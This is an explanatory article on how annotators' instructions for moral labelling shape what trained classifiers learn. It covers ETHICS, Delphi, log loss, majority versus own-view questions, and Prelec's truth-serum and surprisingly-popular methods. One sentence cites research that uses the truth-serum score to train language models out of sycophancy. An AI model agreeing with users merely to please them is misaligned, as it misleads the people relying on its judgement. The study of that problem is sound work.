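# Descriptive and prescriptive instructions in moral annotation

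## What annotators are asked and what a model learns from their answers

In moral annotation, people label written examples, usually a sentence or two about something somebody did, with moral judgements so that a machine-learning system can learn to predict such judgements for new examples. The ETHICS dataset, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) presented in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, has more than 130,000 examples. The Commonsense Norm Bank has 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) used it to train Delphi, a system that answers a phrase such as "helping a friend" with a short verdict such as "it's good".

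Researchers may ask annotators what most people would say about an act, whether it is in fact wrong, how they personally feel about it, or whether it breaks a written rule. Sometimes researchers ask only for the facts and work out the verdict later. Researchers classify these instructions as "descriptive" or "prescriptive", but they disagree on what the two words mean. The choice of question matters because a trained model reproduces, as closely as it can, the pattern of answers to the question the annotators were asked.

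### From an instruction to a trained model

In one case from ETHICS, a customer gets too much change from a clerk and knowingly leaves with it. Hendrycks and colleagues use the case to test whether a model can match behaviour to character traits, but it works equally well as a question of right and wrong.

A researcher who wants a label for this case first writes an instruction and then recruits annotators, who read and label each example. The annotator pool is the group the researcher recruits from. For ETHICS, the pool was English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain, whom the team reached largely through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

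Suppose ten annotators read the case, and seven answer "wrong" and three "not wrong". Most training software expects one answer per example, so the usual next step is to take the majority label, which is the answer most annotators gave. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) describes this vote as the most common way of combining annotations, with the result typically stored as a "hard" 0 or 1. The case gets a 1, for "wrong", and the three dissenting answers are left out of the data. A soft label keeps the share of annotators who gave each answer, so the same case gets 0.7 for "wrong".

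A researcher may also apply a consensus filter, a rule that discards examples on which too few annotators agree. For the commonsense-morality part of ETHICS, five workers relabelled each short example, and the team kept it only if at least four of them agreed. If each worker independently had a 70% chance of labelling a contested example "wrong", this filter would discard it about 44% of the time.

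The surviving labels are used to train a classifier. Hendrycks and colleagues started with language models such as BERT, which had already learned general patterns of English from large bodies of text, and fine-tuned them by adjusting their internal parameters on the labelled examples. For a yes/no label, the model's last step converts its result to a number *p* between 0 and 1. Training compares *p* with the label, computes a penalty (the loss) and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The finished model gives a *p* for any text, including texts that no annotator has read.

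One BERT model fine-tuned on ETHICS classified "I kicked my dog" as wrong with 99.7% confidence. The mathematics of the loss supports reading that figure as an estimate of how likely the sentence is to be labeled wrong, not as near-certainty that kicking the dog is wrong. The meaning of that estimate depends on what the annotators were asked.

### Five questions about one act

The table gives a sample wording of each question for the change case.

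| Question | Sample wording | What an answer records |
|---|---|---|
| Majority question | "Would most people say that the customer did something wrong?" | A second-order belief, that is, a belief about what other people believe |
| Rightness question | "Was it wrong of the customer to leave with the extra money?" | The annotator's answer to the moral question itself |
| Own-view question | "Do you personally feel that the customer did something wrong?" | The annotator's own reaction |
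| Rule question | "Shop rule: customers who notice that they have received too much change must return it. Did the customer break this rule?" | The annotator's reading of the rule and of the case |
| Fact question | "Did the clerk hand over too much money? Did the customer notice? Did she leave without returning it?" | Three observations, from which the researcher derives "wrong" if all three answers are yes |

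One annotator can give different answers to these questions without contradicting herself. She may think that a large supermarket can bear the loss and feel no disapproval, while knowing that most people would disapprove and that the customer broke the shop's rule. Her label is then "not wrong" under the own-view question and "wrong" under the majority and rule questions. The rightness and own-view questions are more similar, and many annotators will probably treat them as the same. They still differ, because someone can say "it bothers me, but I can't honestly call it wrong", where the first half answers the own-view question and the second half answers the rightness question.

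Real instructions vary in the same way. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) asked one group of annotators for their own view of Twitter posts ("Do you personally feel this post is hateful?") and asked another group to apply a rule to the same posts ("Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?"). They told the first group to disregard whether other people would find the post hateful, and the second to disregard their own feelings. In ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues asked about the majority's view, but they put the question to the language model GPT-3 rather than to annotators: "Would most people believe this reasonable or unreasonable to say?"

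An instruction also contains guidance beyond its question, and that guidance can change the answers. Annotators fill gaps in a short text with their own assumptions. For example, one may imagine that the customer was destitute, and another that she came back with the money the next morning. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), a comparison of human and machine moral judgements, therefore told annotators to judge the scenario as stated, assume ordinary circumstances and add no hypothetical facts. It also told them to focus on ethics, and to consider law or etiquette only if it bore directly on the case. ETHICS also assumes normal circumstances. It treats "I broke into a building" as wrong, although a firefighter might have good reason to do it.

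### What log loss rewards

The standard loss for a yes/no label is log loss, also known as binary cross-entropy. If the model gives "yes" a probability of *p*, the penalty is −log *p* when the label is yes and −log(1 − *p*) when it is no, so a confident wrong prediction gets a much larger penalty than a hesitant one. Minimising this loss means choosing the parameters that make the observed labels most probable, as Berzal (2025) explains in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*.

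Fix one text *x*. Let *Y* be the label that an annotator from the pool gives it under the instruction, and let η be the probability that *Y* = 1. In the change case, η is the chance that an annotator answers "wrong". A model that outputs *p* for this text pays, on average,

$$L(p) = -\eta \log p - (1-\eta)\log(1-p).$$

Differentiating with respect to *p* gives

$$L'(p) = -\frac{\eta}{p} + \frac{1-\eta}{1-p} = \frac{p-\eta}{p(1-p)}.$$

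The average loss slopes down when *p* is below η and up when *p* is above it, so its only minimum is at *p* = η. The best possible output is therefore the probability of the label given the text.

When η = 0.7, a model that outputs 0.7 has an average log loss of 0.61. The loss rises to 0.69 for an output of 0.5, 0.76 for 0.9, and 1.39 for 0.99. It is so high at 0.99 because the model incurs a large loss on each of the three in ten annotators who answer "not wrong".

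*Dynamics to decision* (2026) reaches the same result by splitting the average loss in two:

$$L(p) = H(\eta) + D_{KL}(\eta \,\|\, p).$$

The first term, the entropy of the label, depends only on how divided the annotators are. No model can achieve an average loss below it, so the minimum for the change case is 0.61. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between η and *p* and is zero only when they are equal. The same argument applies to labels with more than two values and to squared error, where the average penalty is η(1 − η) + (*p* − η)², again smallest at *p* = η.

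Some losses behave differently. Berzal shows that the prediction with the lowest mean absolute error is the conditional median. If 70% of annotators answer yes (1) and 30% answer no (0), the median is 1, so a model trained to that optimum would output the majority answer without indicating the size of the majority.

The derivation assumes ideal conditions, which *Dynamics to decision* states for a whole dataset: the model must reach the lowest possible average loss over the full population of texts, and it must be able to represent the true function η. Actual training uses a finite sample, often with one label per text, so the model has to estimate η for a new text from similar texts. These estimates can be poor. Hendrycks and colleagues found that their BERT model gave a 55% probability of clear wrongness to a sentence about advising "Lauren" to have her ovaries sterilised to improve the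 gene pool, but 46% when they changed the name to "Ruth". Annotators' answers seem unlikely to shift that much with the name.

The probability η also does not distinguish a dissenter from somebody who misread the text, and better training would not change this. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) derives the same minimiser for cross-entropy while studying labels that are mistakes. If three annotators in ten answer "not wrong" because they overlooked the word "knowingly", the model's best output is 0.7, the same as if all three had thought the matter through and disagreed.

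### The instruction as part of the target

The target of a model is the quantity that training on a set of labels drives it to predict. By the derivation above, the target for a yes/no label is a probability, and that probability belongs to particular people answering a particular question. Writing *q* for the instruction and *A* for the annotator pool makes this explicit:

$$\eta_{q,A}(x) = P(Y = 1 \mid x,\ q,\ A).$$

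The model normally receives only *x* as input. If every annotator of a dataset came from the same pool and read the same instruction, *q* and *A* are constant across the training data. The model's parameters still reflect that particular *q* and *A*, but the model can't learn how its output should change with them.

Suppose that seven in ten annotators personally feel that the customer did wrong, while nine in ten think that most people would say so. For the same sentence, a model trained on the first set of answers would ideally give 0.7, and a model trained on the second would give 0.9. Each figure is correct for its own question. The usual check on held-out examples would not reveal a badly chosen question, because the held-out labels normally come from the same instruction as the training labels. Detecting the mismatch requires a test set labelled under the question the researcher cares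 about. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *Judging facts, judging norms* and found that models trained on answers to fact questions predicted too many violations when measured against people's direct judgements of whether a rule was broken.

How a researcher combines the answers also affects the target. After a majority vote, *Y* is the majority label, and the usual baseline classifier, described in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), outputs the probability of that label. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) shows, for a simplified logistic model, that a classifier fitted to majority votes is roughly calibrated to the chance that a majority is right rather than the chance that a single annotator is. With five independent annotators who each give a label with probability η = 0.7, the target rises from 0.7 to about 0.84.

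The 99.7% for "I kicked my dog" estimates the probability that such a sentence is labeled "wrong", given the workers the ETHICS team recruited, the instruction they followed and the agreement rule that decided which examples stayed. It does not measure how wrong the act is, and it can't be read as the probability that a moral claim is true without a reason to think that these workers' filtered answers track moral truth. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* does not make that assumption, and treats its majority label as "a pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth".

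To interpret a moral classifier, one therefore needs to know the wording its annotators read. Balagopalan and colleagues propose that anyone who produces a dataset or a model should disclose the labelling prompts and state which uses the labels suit. They consider such disclosure rare.

### Three uses of "descriptive" and "prescriptive"

In ethics, a descriptive statement reports what people believe, and a prescriptive statement concerns what they ought to do. Jiang and colleagues illustrate the difference with "people think abandoning babies is bad" and "abandoning babies is bad". Philosophers use "normative" as a synonym for "prescriptive", but social scientists often use it for behaviour that is statistically common. Behaviour can be normative in one sense and not the other. For example, smoking in enclosed spaces was once common in much of the world even though it was harmful.

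In this usage, the majority question is descriptive and the rightness question is prescriptive. The own-view question is hard to classify, because the annotator expresses a moral judgement while the researcher who tallies the replies collects a fact about opinions. The same is true of the rightness question. An annotator may intend "it was wrong" as a claim about how people ought to behave, but the dataset records only that she gave this answer, and the model learns how often people like her give it. So even a prescriptive question produces a descriptive target. Jiang and colleagues accept this consequence for Delphi, and acknowledge that claiming everyone should abide by the dominant opinion would take additional arguments, which they do not offer.

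Röttger and colleagues took the terms "descriptive" and "prescriptive" from linguistics and ethics and applied them to how researchers instruct annotators. In the descriptive paradigm, researchers encourage annotators to give their own views, so the dataset works like a detailed survey. In the prescriptive paradigm, annotators apply one view, which the researcher has written into the guidelines. The prescription tells annotators how to label. A content moderator who follows a platform's policy while thinking it mistaken still produces prescriptive labels, whether or not the policy is good.

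The own-view question is thus their descriptive case and the rule question their prescriptive one. The majority question falls outside the scheme, since the descriptive prompt tells annotators to set other people's opinions aside. A bare rightness question falls between the two paradigms because it neither asks for personal feeling nor gives annotators a written view to use instead. Röttger and colleagues regard data collected without a choice between the paradigms as "an undesirable middle ground". Of eleven English-language datasets on hate speech and other abuse that they reviewed, two aligned clearly with neither paradigm.

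Balagopalan and colleagues draw a different distinction. In their descriptive condition, annotators report whether certain features are present in an image or comment without seeing any rule, and the researchers derive the verdict from those reports by if-then logic. In their normative condition, annotators see the rule and judge whether the image or comment violates it. Annotators answer the fact question in the first condition and one form of the rule question in the second.

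Balagopalan and colleagues classify both of Röttger and colleagues' paradigms as "descriptive". They reason that hatefulness is a feature of the post, albeit a subjective one, whether annotators judge it by feeling or by detailed criteria. No annotator in Röttger and colleagues' experiment had to decide whether a post broke a policy. "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" is therefore a prescriptive prompt for Röttger and colleagues but a descriptive one for Balagopalan and colleagues. The definition of a rule question used for the table of sample wordings covers both "meets the criteria" and "breaks the rule", which a reader who follows Balagopalan and colleagues would treat as two kinds of question.

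| Question | In ethics | Röttger and colleagues | Balagopalan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority question | Descriptive | No place | No place |
| Rightness question | Prescriptive | Between the paradigms | No place |
| Own-view question | Descriptive, if the answers count as survey data | Descriptive | Descriptive |
| Rule question | Neither, unless one endorses the rule | Prescriptive | Normative for "breaks the rule", descriptive for "meets the criteria" |
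| Fact question | Neither, since no moral belief is involved | No place | Descriptive |

People who design moral datasets can easily read too much into the two teams' experiments. Röttger and colleagues compared an own-view question with rule questions on posts that might be hateful. Balagopalan and colleagues compared fact questions with a rule question on clothing, school meals, dogs and online comments. Neither team gave any annotator the majority question or the bare rightness question, so the experiments don't measure how labels change when "would most people say it was wrong?" becomes "was it wrong?".

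## Asking what most people would say

Asking annotators what most people would say collects their second-order beliefs, or beliefs about what other people believe. A researcher could check these beliefs by surveying the population, but no survey could settle whether an act is right.

Write π for the share of the population that judges an act wrong, and *b* for one annotator's estimate of π. She answers yes if *b* is above one half, so the soft label for the case is

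$$\eta_{\text{maj}} = P(b > \tfrac{1}{2}),$$

the share of annotators whose estimate lies above one half. This is the model's target, and it can be far from π even if no annotator makes a mistake. If 55% of the population condemns the act and all the annotators know it, they all answer yes and the soft label is 1. An act that 99% condemn also gets 1. A yes/no majority question therefore loses the size of the majority, and an output of 0.7 from a model trained on it reflects how far annotators disagree about public opinion.

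A designer who needs to know the size of the majority can ask annotators for a number: "Out of 100 people, how many would say that the customer did something wrong?" The expected-agreement ratings in Social Chemistry, one of the datasets used to train Delphi, are a coarser version of this. Training a model on such numbers with squared error pushes its predictions towards the annotators' average estimate, which is useful only if annotators know roughly what other people think.

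### When beliefs about others are the right data

Sometimes the goal of annotation is to predict other people's reactions. For example, if a firm wants a writing assistant to warn users about messages their colleagues would resent, it needs annotators to predict how the colleagues would react, much more than it needs the annotators' own opinions.

Social norms call for a similar question. An early version of *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, by the economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber, starts from the idea that a norm reflects a social consensus about how appropriate a behaviour is. To measure that consensus, the 2013 version asks each respondent to rate how socially appropriate an action is and pays her if her rating matches the one that most other respondents gave. Her best strategy is therefore to work out what everyone will recognise as the accepted answer, whatever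 her own opinion.

Krupka and Weber tried the method on the dictator game, in which one player receives some money and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. Small changes to the set-up alter how much people give, and most theories of social preferences did not account for these differences in giving. They could predict them, in a new experiment and in earlier published data, by combining the norms they had elicited with a concern for money. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, later gave the rating task separately to dictators, recipients and third parties with nothing at stake, and found that the elicited norms did not depend on the role. This is encouraging because moral annotators are nearly always third parties, although dividing money is much simpler than most of the situations in a moral dataset.

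Second-order beliefs might also compensate for an annotator pool that does not resemble the population. A researcher who can recruit only one kind of person can still ask those people what others would say. Election pollsters have tried a similar method, with some success.

### How well people know what others think

In *Asking about social circles improves election predictions* (2018), Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues compared two survey questions before the 2016 US and 2017 French presidential elections. One asked people how they intended to vote, and the other how their social contacts intended to vote. The social-circle question gave better predictions. In the United States, it predicted the overall distribution of vote shares more accurately on two standard measures of polling error, and it also helped predict results at the state and individual levels. *Asking about social circles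 improves election predictions even with many political parties* (2022) reports the same advantage in the 2017 Dutch and 2018 Swedish elections. After the 2020 US election, Galesic wrote that questions about social circles and about each state's expected winner had, on average, predicted the gap between Biden and Trump across states with less error than the traditional question. But these questions had also wrongly pointed to a narrow Electoral College win for Trump, and her poll had too few participants per state for good state-level forecasts.

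One plausible reason for the advantage is that a respondent who describes her friends and relatives effectively adds them to the sample, including those who never answer surveys. This does not mean she could also describe "most people", because a question about the majority covers millions of strangers rather than people she has met and talked to.

The evidence on strangers is less encouraging. Bursztyn and Yang (2022), in *Misperceptions About Others*, reviewed 81 papers, mostly from economics, in which researchers had asked people outside the laboratory about the opinions, beliefs, characteristics or behaviour of others. The papers cover 434 such perceptions and more than a million observations, and 53 of the papers had the data needed for the main meta-analysis. Bursztyn and Yang counted a respondent as correct if their estimate fell within half a standard deviation of the true value.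 More than half of the respondents were correct on only 20% of the perceptions, and over three-quarters were wrong on more than 30%.

Publication bias might inflate these figures, since a paper showing that people misjudge each other is more interesting than one showing that they don't. Bursztyn and Yang reduced the problem by including any paper that measured beliefs about others, even if misperception wasn't its subject. Most of the topics are political or economic, but some resemble what a moral dataset would contain, such as gender norms and the moral values of the opposing party.

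Three of their other findings matter more to a dataset designer than the overall error rate. First, errors fall mostly on one side of the truth. Random errors would largely cancel out across fifty annotators, but a shared error remains after averaging, and adding annotators only makes the wrong figure more precise. Second, errors are considerably larger about out-groups than about people's own group, so second-order beliefs are least reliable about the people a skewed pool leaves out. Third, people's own attitudes correlate with what they think others' attitudes are. An annotator who disapproves of an act tends to expect more disapproval from others, so the pool's guesses reproduce some of its skew.

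That last tendency is sometimes justified. Someone with no other information about public opinion should treat her own view as a sample of one, so she can reasonably give a somewhat higher estimate of how common it is than a person with the opposite view would. The Bayesian truth serum, described below, depends on people reasoning this way.

### Annotators predicting other groups

In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) studied judgements of offensiveness, which involve morality only indirectly. They took 2,310 YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC: 1,110 from comments in general, 600 containing the word "gun" and 600 containing "abortion". About 20 annotators read each comment. Each annotator rated how offensive they found it, and then how offensive supporters of the other political camps (among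 Democrats, Republicans and Independents) would find it.

Of the 117 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in a pilot, 66% were Democrats, 23% Republicans and 11% Independents. For the main study, the team required at least six annotators from each group for every comment.

The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which compares two sets of labels and corrects for chance. A kappa of 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is full agreement. The table gives the kappa values for the general comments. The third column compares a group's own answers with outsiders' predictions of those answers. The fourth compares the group's answers with what the outsiders themselves found offensive.

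| Group whose offence is in question | Outsiders | Kappa with the outsiders' predictions | Kappa with the outsiders' own views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Democrats | Independents | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.43 | 0.43 |

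Asking annotators for a prediction barely helped, with an average gain of less than 0.01 across the six rows. Independents' own reactions were a slightly better guide to what Republicans find offensive than their predictions were. The differences are small enough to be noise, and each group's label is a majority vote among perhaps six or seven people, which limits how high any of these values could go. Still, a question designed to help annotators see past their own reactions should have produced a visible gain.

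Outsiders also agreed with each other more than with the people they were describing. Democrats' and Independents' predictions about Republicans matched at 0.49, against 0.37 and 0.35 with the Republicans' actual answers. On the abortion comments the gap was much wider. Republicans and Independents agreed at 0.57 on what Democrats would find offensive, and their predictions agreed with what Democrats did find offensive at −0.05 and 0.00, which is chance level. (On the gun comments nearly all the values are close to zero, including those between the groups' own views, so the predictions there are hard to judge.)

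Weerasooriya and colleagues point out that a team of moderators made up of Democrats and Independents would label what offends Republicans fairly consistently and could still be wrong. Agreement among annotators is the usual evidence that labels are good, but when annotators are asked what most people would say, it may show only that they share a stereotype.

### When a majority does not know it is one

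Suppose 100 annotators, a fair sample of the population, consider one act. Privately, 60 of them judge it wrong, but only 25 think most people would call it wrong. So at least 35 annotators judge the act wrong but don't think most people would. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance.

The own-view question gives a soft label of 0.60 and the majority question gives 0.25. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, a model trained on answers to the own-view question classifies the act as wrong, and a model trained on answers to the majority question classifies it as not wrong. Most people in this population judge the act wrong, so asking annotators for their own view identifies the majority's judgment correctly, while asking them what the majority thinks does not.

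Common ways of cleaning labels make the error worse. If five randomly drawn annotators answer each question and the researcher keeps their majority label, the probability of "wrong" rises from 0.60 to 0.68 under the own-view question and falls from 0.25 to 0.10 under the majority question. If a consensus filter also requires four of the five to agree, the case survives 42% of the time with own-view answers and 65% with majority-question answers, and nearly 98% of the surviving majority-question labels are "not wrong". The filter favours the misperception because people agree more about what others think than about the act.

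The 75 annotators are right on one reading of the question. "Would most people *say* it was wrong?" can refer to what people would say aloud, among neighbours or colleagues. If the 35 who feel outnumbered keep quiet, most people wouldn't say it was wrong, and the label of 0.25 correctly describes public behaviour. A designer who wants private judgements should ask what most people privately think, or say in the instruction that the imagined respondents answer anonymously.

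Payment can favour either reading. Under the Krupka–Weber method, annotators with these beliefs would mostly give the lenient rating and be paid despite their mistake about private opinion, because most of the others would give it too. A researcher who instead pays annotators for closely estimating the share of people who privately condemn the act would reward the 25. The first scheme measures the norm as people perceive it, which is probably what a researcher needs to forecast behaviour, since people act on their perceptions. The second rewards accuracy about private opinion, but the researcher has to collect some own-view answers to score it.

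### When the pool is skewed

The opposite case is one in which the own-view question fails. Members of group A call an act wrong 90% of the time, and members of group B 20% of the time. The population is half A and half B, but the pool is 90% A. The pool's own views give

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.83,$$

while the true share in the population is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

If researchers instead ask the same pool what percentage of the population would call the act wrong, annotators who know both groups' rates and the population's make-up will all answer 55%. Real annotators will be less accurate. If the A annotators know their own group's rate but believe that half of B disapproves, when only 20% does, they will answer 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 70%. If the B annotators know their own group's rate but think 60% of A disapproves, they will answer 40%. The pool's average estimate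 is then 67%, which is 12 points too high, while the share of the pool that calls the act wrong is 28 points too high.

The A annotators don't need to know much about B for this to work. If the B annotators answer correctly, the average guess beats the pool's own views as long as the A annotators put B's disapproval below about 82%. The improvement disappears if everyone assumes that the whole population resembles their own group, because the A annotators would then answer 90% and the B annotators 20%, and the average would be 83% again. Bursztyn and Yang found that people's own attitudes affect their estimates, and Weerasooriya and colleagues found that outsiders' predictions were hardly better than their own reactions. A designer should therefore expect an average between 67% and 83%.

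These gains depend on asking for a percentage. If the researcher instead asks the same annotators whether most people would condemn the act, those who estimate 70% answer yes and those who estimate 40% answer no. The soft label is then 0.90, which is further from 0.55 than the biased figure the researcher was trying to correct. It correctly indicates that a majority condemns the act, but it doesn't measure how large that majority is.

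If the researcher knows which group each annotator belongs to, she doesn't need their guesses about what others would say. She can average the ratings within each group and weight the two averages by the groups' shares of the population, which gives 0.55. With 100 annotators, 10 of them from B, the standard error is about 0.065. This is sizeable but much smaller than the bias of 0.28, and recruiting more annotators from B reduces the standard error. Weerasooriya and colleagues' quotas served a similar purpose. Guesses about others are worth collecting mainly when some group can't be recruited at all, or when nobody knows which groups matter.

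### The Bayesian truth serum

The two worked cases suggest asking both questions, so that each can serve as a check on the other. Dražen Prelec, a researcher at MIT, built a scoring method on this pairing in 2004, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict how the other respondents' answers will be distributed. Each then receives a score,

$$\log\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \alpha \sum_j \bar{x}_j \log\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j},$$

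where *k* is the answer she gave, *x̄* is the actual share of respondents who gave an answer, *ȳ* is the (geometric) average of the shares that respondents predicted for it, *y* is her own prediction and α sets the weight of the second part. The second part rewards accurate predictions. The first rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

Suppose 60% of annotators judge an act wrong, but the average prediction was 40% for "wrong" and 60% for "not wrong". An annotator who answered "wrong" gets log(0.60/0.40), or about +0.41, for the first part of the score, and one who answered "not wrong" gets about −0.41.

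A respondent who thinks an act is wrong can treat her own view as a sample of one, which gives her a reason to think the view is common. People who disagree with her lack that reason. She therefore expects the average prediction to underestimate how many people share her view, so she expects her honest answer to score best. This holds as long as she believes that others are answering honestly.

The method was meant for subjective questions, and its formula doesn't include a correct answer, so its guarantee extends to moral questions. But the guarantee covers only sincerity. The method rewards an annotator for reporting what she really thinks about the act, even if that is a prejudice.

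Its assumptions also limit its use in annotation. Respondents must start from the same background beliefs about how opinion might be distributed, and annotators from polarised groups may well not. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that the researcher does not need to know what those beliefs are. Respondents must also be uncertain about each other's answers. If everyone knew the exact rates in groups A and B and the make-up of the pool, predictions would equal the actual shares, both answers would score zero on the first part, and the incentive to be honest would vanish.

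The pool must also be large, because the researcher compares predictions with observed frequencies. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the score to train language models not to agree with users for the sake of it. Even with its group size of 64, the score contains a distortion of order 1/64, because each answer counts towards the frequency used to score it. Moral datasets more typically have five annotators per example, so each annotator's own answer makes up a fifth of the answers used to calculate the frequency. Prelec gave a second formula for small groups, which leaves out the two respondents being compared.

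### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, used the same pair of questions to find out which answer is true. Their rule is to choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

If you ask a crowd whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people say yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who say no usually know about Harrisburg and know that most people don't, so they expect to be outnumbered. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore higher than its actual share of the votes, which makes the correct answer, "no," the surprisingly popular one.

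The proof for two possible answers is short. Let *s* be the share of votes that the correct answer gets in the actual world, and *t* the share it would get in a world where it was incorrect. People vote on evidence, and evidence for an answer is more common where the answer is true, so *s* is larger than *t*. A respondent doesn't know which world she is in. If she gives the actual world a probability of *w*, she predicts

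$$ws + (1-w)t,$$

which is below *s* unless she is certain. Averaged over respondents, the prediction for the correct answer is always too low. In their illustration, 60% vote yes in the actual world and 90% would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital. Every prediction falls between the two, the actual 60% comes in below the average prediction, and "no" wins although it has only 40% of the votes.

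Tests of the rule covered 490 items with checkable answers: US state capitals with three groups of respondents, general-knowledge questions, dermatologists' judgements of whether a skin lesion was malignant, and the market prices of artworks estimated by art professionals and by students. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote overall, with a reduction of 48% on the state capitals and only 14% on the general-knowledge questions.

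The 48% makes the rule look better than it is, because each of those items named the largest city in the state, a kind of question that misleads crowds. The general-knowledge study, the only one with workers from Mechanical Turk, is closer to the conditions of moral annotation. Those workers' average predictions mostly fell between 40% and 60%, which left the rule little room to overturn a majority. The team had also chosen the questions so that the majority was wrong on about half of them in a pilot. Nobody knows how often the majority is wrong in a moral dataset, or how to measure it.

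### Whether the rule works for moral questions

The proof isn't specific to geography, and Prelec and colleagues suggest using the rule for questions without a checkable answer, such as those about artistic merit or legal disputes. However, every item they scored had an answer key. They also asked the art professionals and students whether they liked each work and how many others would, but left those answers out of their analysis.

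Applying the proof to "was it wrong?" requires assuming that the question has a correct answer and that *s* is larger than *t*, meaning that more people condemn the act if it really is wrong than would if it were not. Respondents must also share expectations about both numbers. People learn capitals from maps and schools, so their votes on capitals depend on the truth. Philosophers dispute whether moral convictions depend on moral truth in a similar way. Someone who thinks that people absorb their convictions from their upbringing, whatever the truth may be, has no reason to accept that *s* exceeds *t*.

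Two invented cases show what can go wrong. In one town, 30% of people privately think it acceptable for a landlord to turn away foreign tenants, but on average people predict that only 10% do. In another, where beating schoolchildren is a long-established practice, 30% privately think it wrong, and the average prediction is again 10%. The surprisingly popular answers are that turning away the tenants is acceptable and that beating the children is wrong. Few readers would accept both results, though the votes and predictions follow the same pattern. A minority that is larger than expected may have noticed something the majority missed, or may have been hiding an opinion it is ashamed of.

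The rule is more plausible when a moral disagreement comes from a factual one. In the change case, suppose some annotators have worked in a shop and know that the owner takes missing money out of the clerk's wages. They judge the customer harshly and expect most others, who don't know this, to be more lenient. They are then like the people who know about Harrisburg, and a surprisingly high share of "wrong" answers would be a sign that some annotators know a relevant fact that others don't.

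The rule also fails if annotators predict the answers of a different group from the one that votes. In the example with groups A and B, 83% of the pool answered "wrong" and its average estimate for the whole population was 67%, so "wrong" looks surprisingly popular. If the pool were 90% B and each group held the same beliefs, 27% would answer "wrong" and the average estimate would be 43%, so the rule would select "not wrong". The population and everyone's opinions are the same in both cases, and only the recruitment differs. A researcher who uses the rule must therefore ask annotators to predict the answers of the other annotators in the pool, not those of "most people".

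The gap between answers and predictions is worth recording even without the rule. Prelec and colleagues' general-knowledge respondents took 17 seconds on average to give a true-or-false answer, a confidence rating and a prediction, so a second question about the same sentence adds little time. If 60% of annotators condemn an act but their average prediction is 40%, a majority question would probably have given the wrong verdict on private opinion. The designer can find such cases before training and decide for each purpose whether the model should predict what people think or what they suppose others think.

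## Asking what is right

An annotator who reads "Was it wrong of the customer to leave with the extra money?" has to judge the act, and other people's opinions matter only if she thinks they bear on the answer. She can draw only on her own opinion, so the rightness question yields labels about opinion, as the majority question does, even though it can seem to collect labels about morality itself.

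### What a sincere answer records

The philosopher Gareth Evans, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), described how people work out what they believe. If you ask someone whether she thinks there will be a third world war, she considers the state of the world rather than searching her mind for a stored belief. She would do the same if you asked her simply whether there will be one.

Moral questions work the same way. To answer "Do you believe the customer did wrong?", an annotator thinks about the customer, the clerk and the money. To answer "Did the customer do wrong?", she thinks about the same things and writes down her conclusion, which is her belief. If her belief is mistaken, she can't write down the true answer instead, because she can't tell that she is mistaken. It would be absurd for her to say "It was wrong, but I don't believe it was", although both halves could be true.

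Let *W* equal 1 if the act is wrong and 0 if it isn't, and let *B* equal 1 if the annotator believes it is wrong. A sincere annotator's label *Y* equals *B*, so the target is

$$\eta_{\text{right}}(x) = P(B = 1 \mid x, A).$$

The target does not include *W*, and the label matches the truth only when *B* = *W*. Someone who thinks there are no moral truths can delete *W* without changing the target.

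A dermatologist who labels a skin lesion malignant also reports a belief, but a biopsy can show that she was mistaken. Nobody has a comparable test for whether the customer did wrong, so a researcher can't measure how often *B* and *W* agree.

Collecting more answers doesn't solve the problem. Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that majorities become more reliable as they grow if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and voters err independently. If each annotator has a 60% chance of being right about an act, the majority among 101 annotators is right about 98% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the majority is right about 2% of the time. In both cases about 60% of annotators would typically agree, so the level of agreement doesn't show whether the majority is right. It is also doubtful that annotators err independently, since those who grew up with the same practice tend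 to make the same mistakes about it.

### Feelings and judgements

Evans's point applies to beliefs, but questions about an annotator's own view often ask about feelings. An annotator can answer "Do you personally feel that the customer did something wrong?" by noticing her own irritation, without asking whether it is justified. If the researcher instead asks "Do you believe it was wrong?", annotators should give nearly the same labels as they would if asked whether it was wrong.

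The rightness question might make people reflect more, because someone who has to say whether an act *was* wrong may stop to ask whether her reaction is a good reason for saying so. But a worker who earns a few cents per sentence and has two hundred to get through will probably write down her first reaction with either wording. Direct evidence seems to be lacking. A researcher could collect it cheaply by giving the two wordings to random halves of one pool of annotators and comparing the labels and the time taken.

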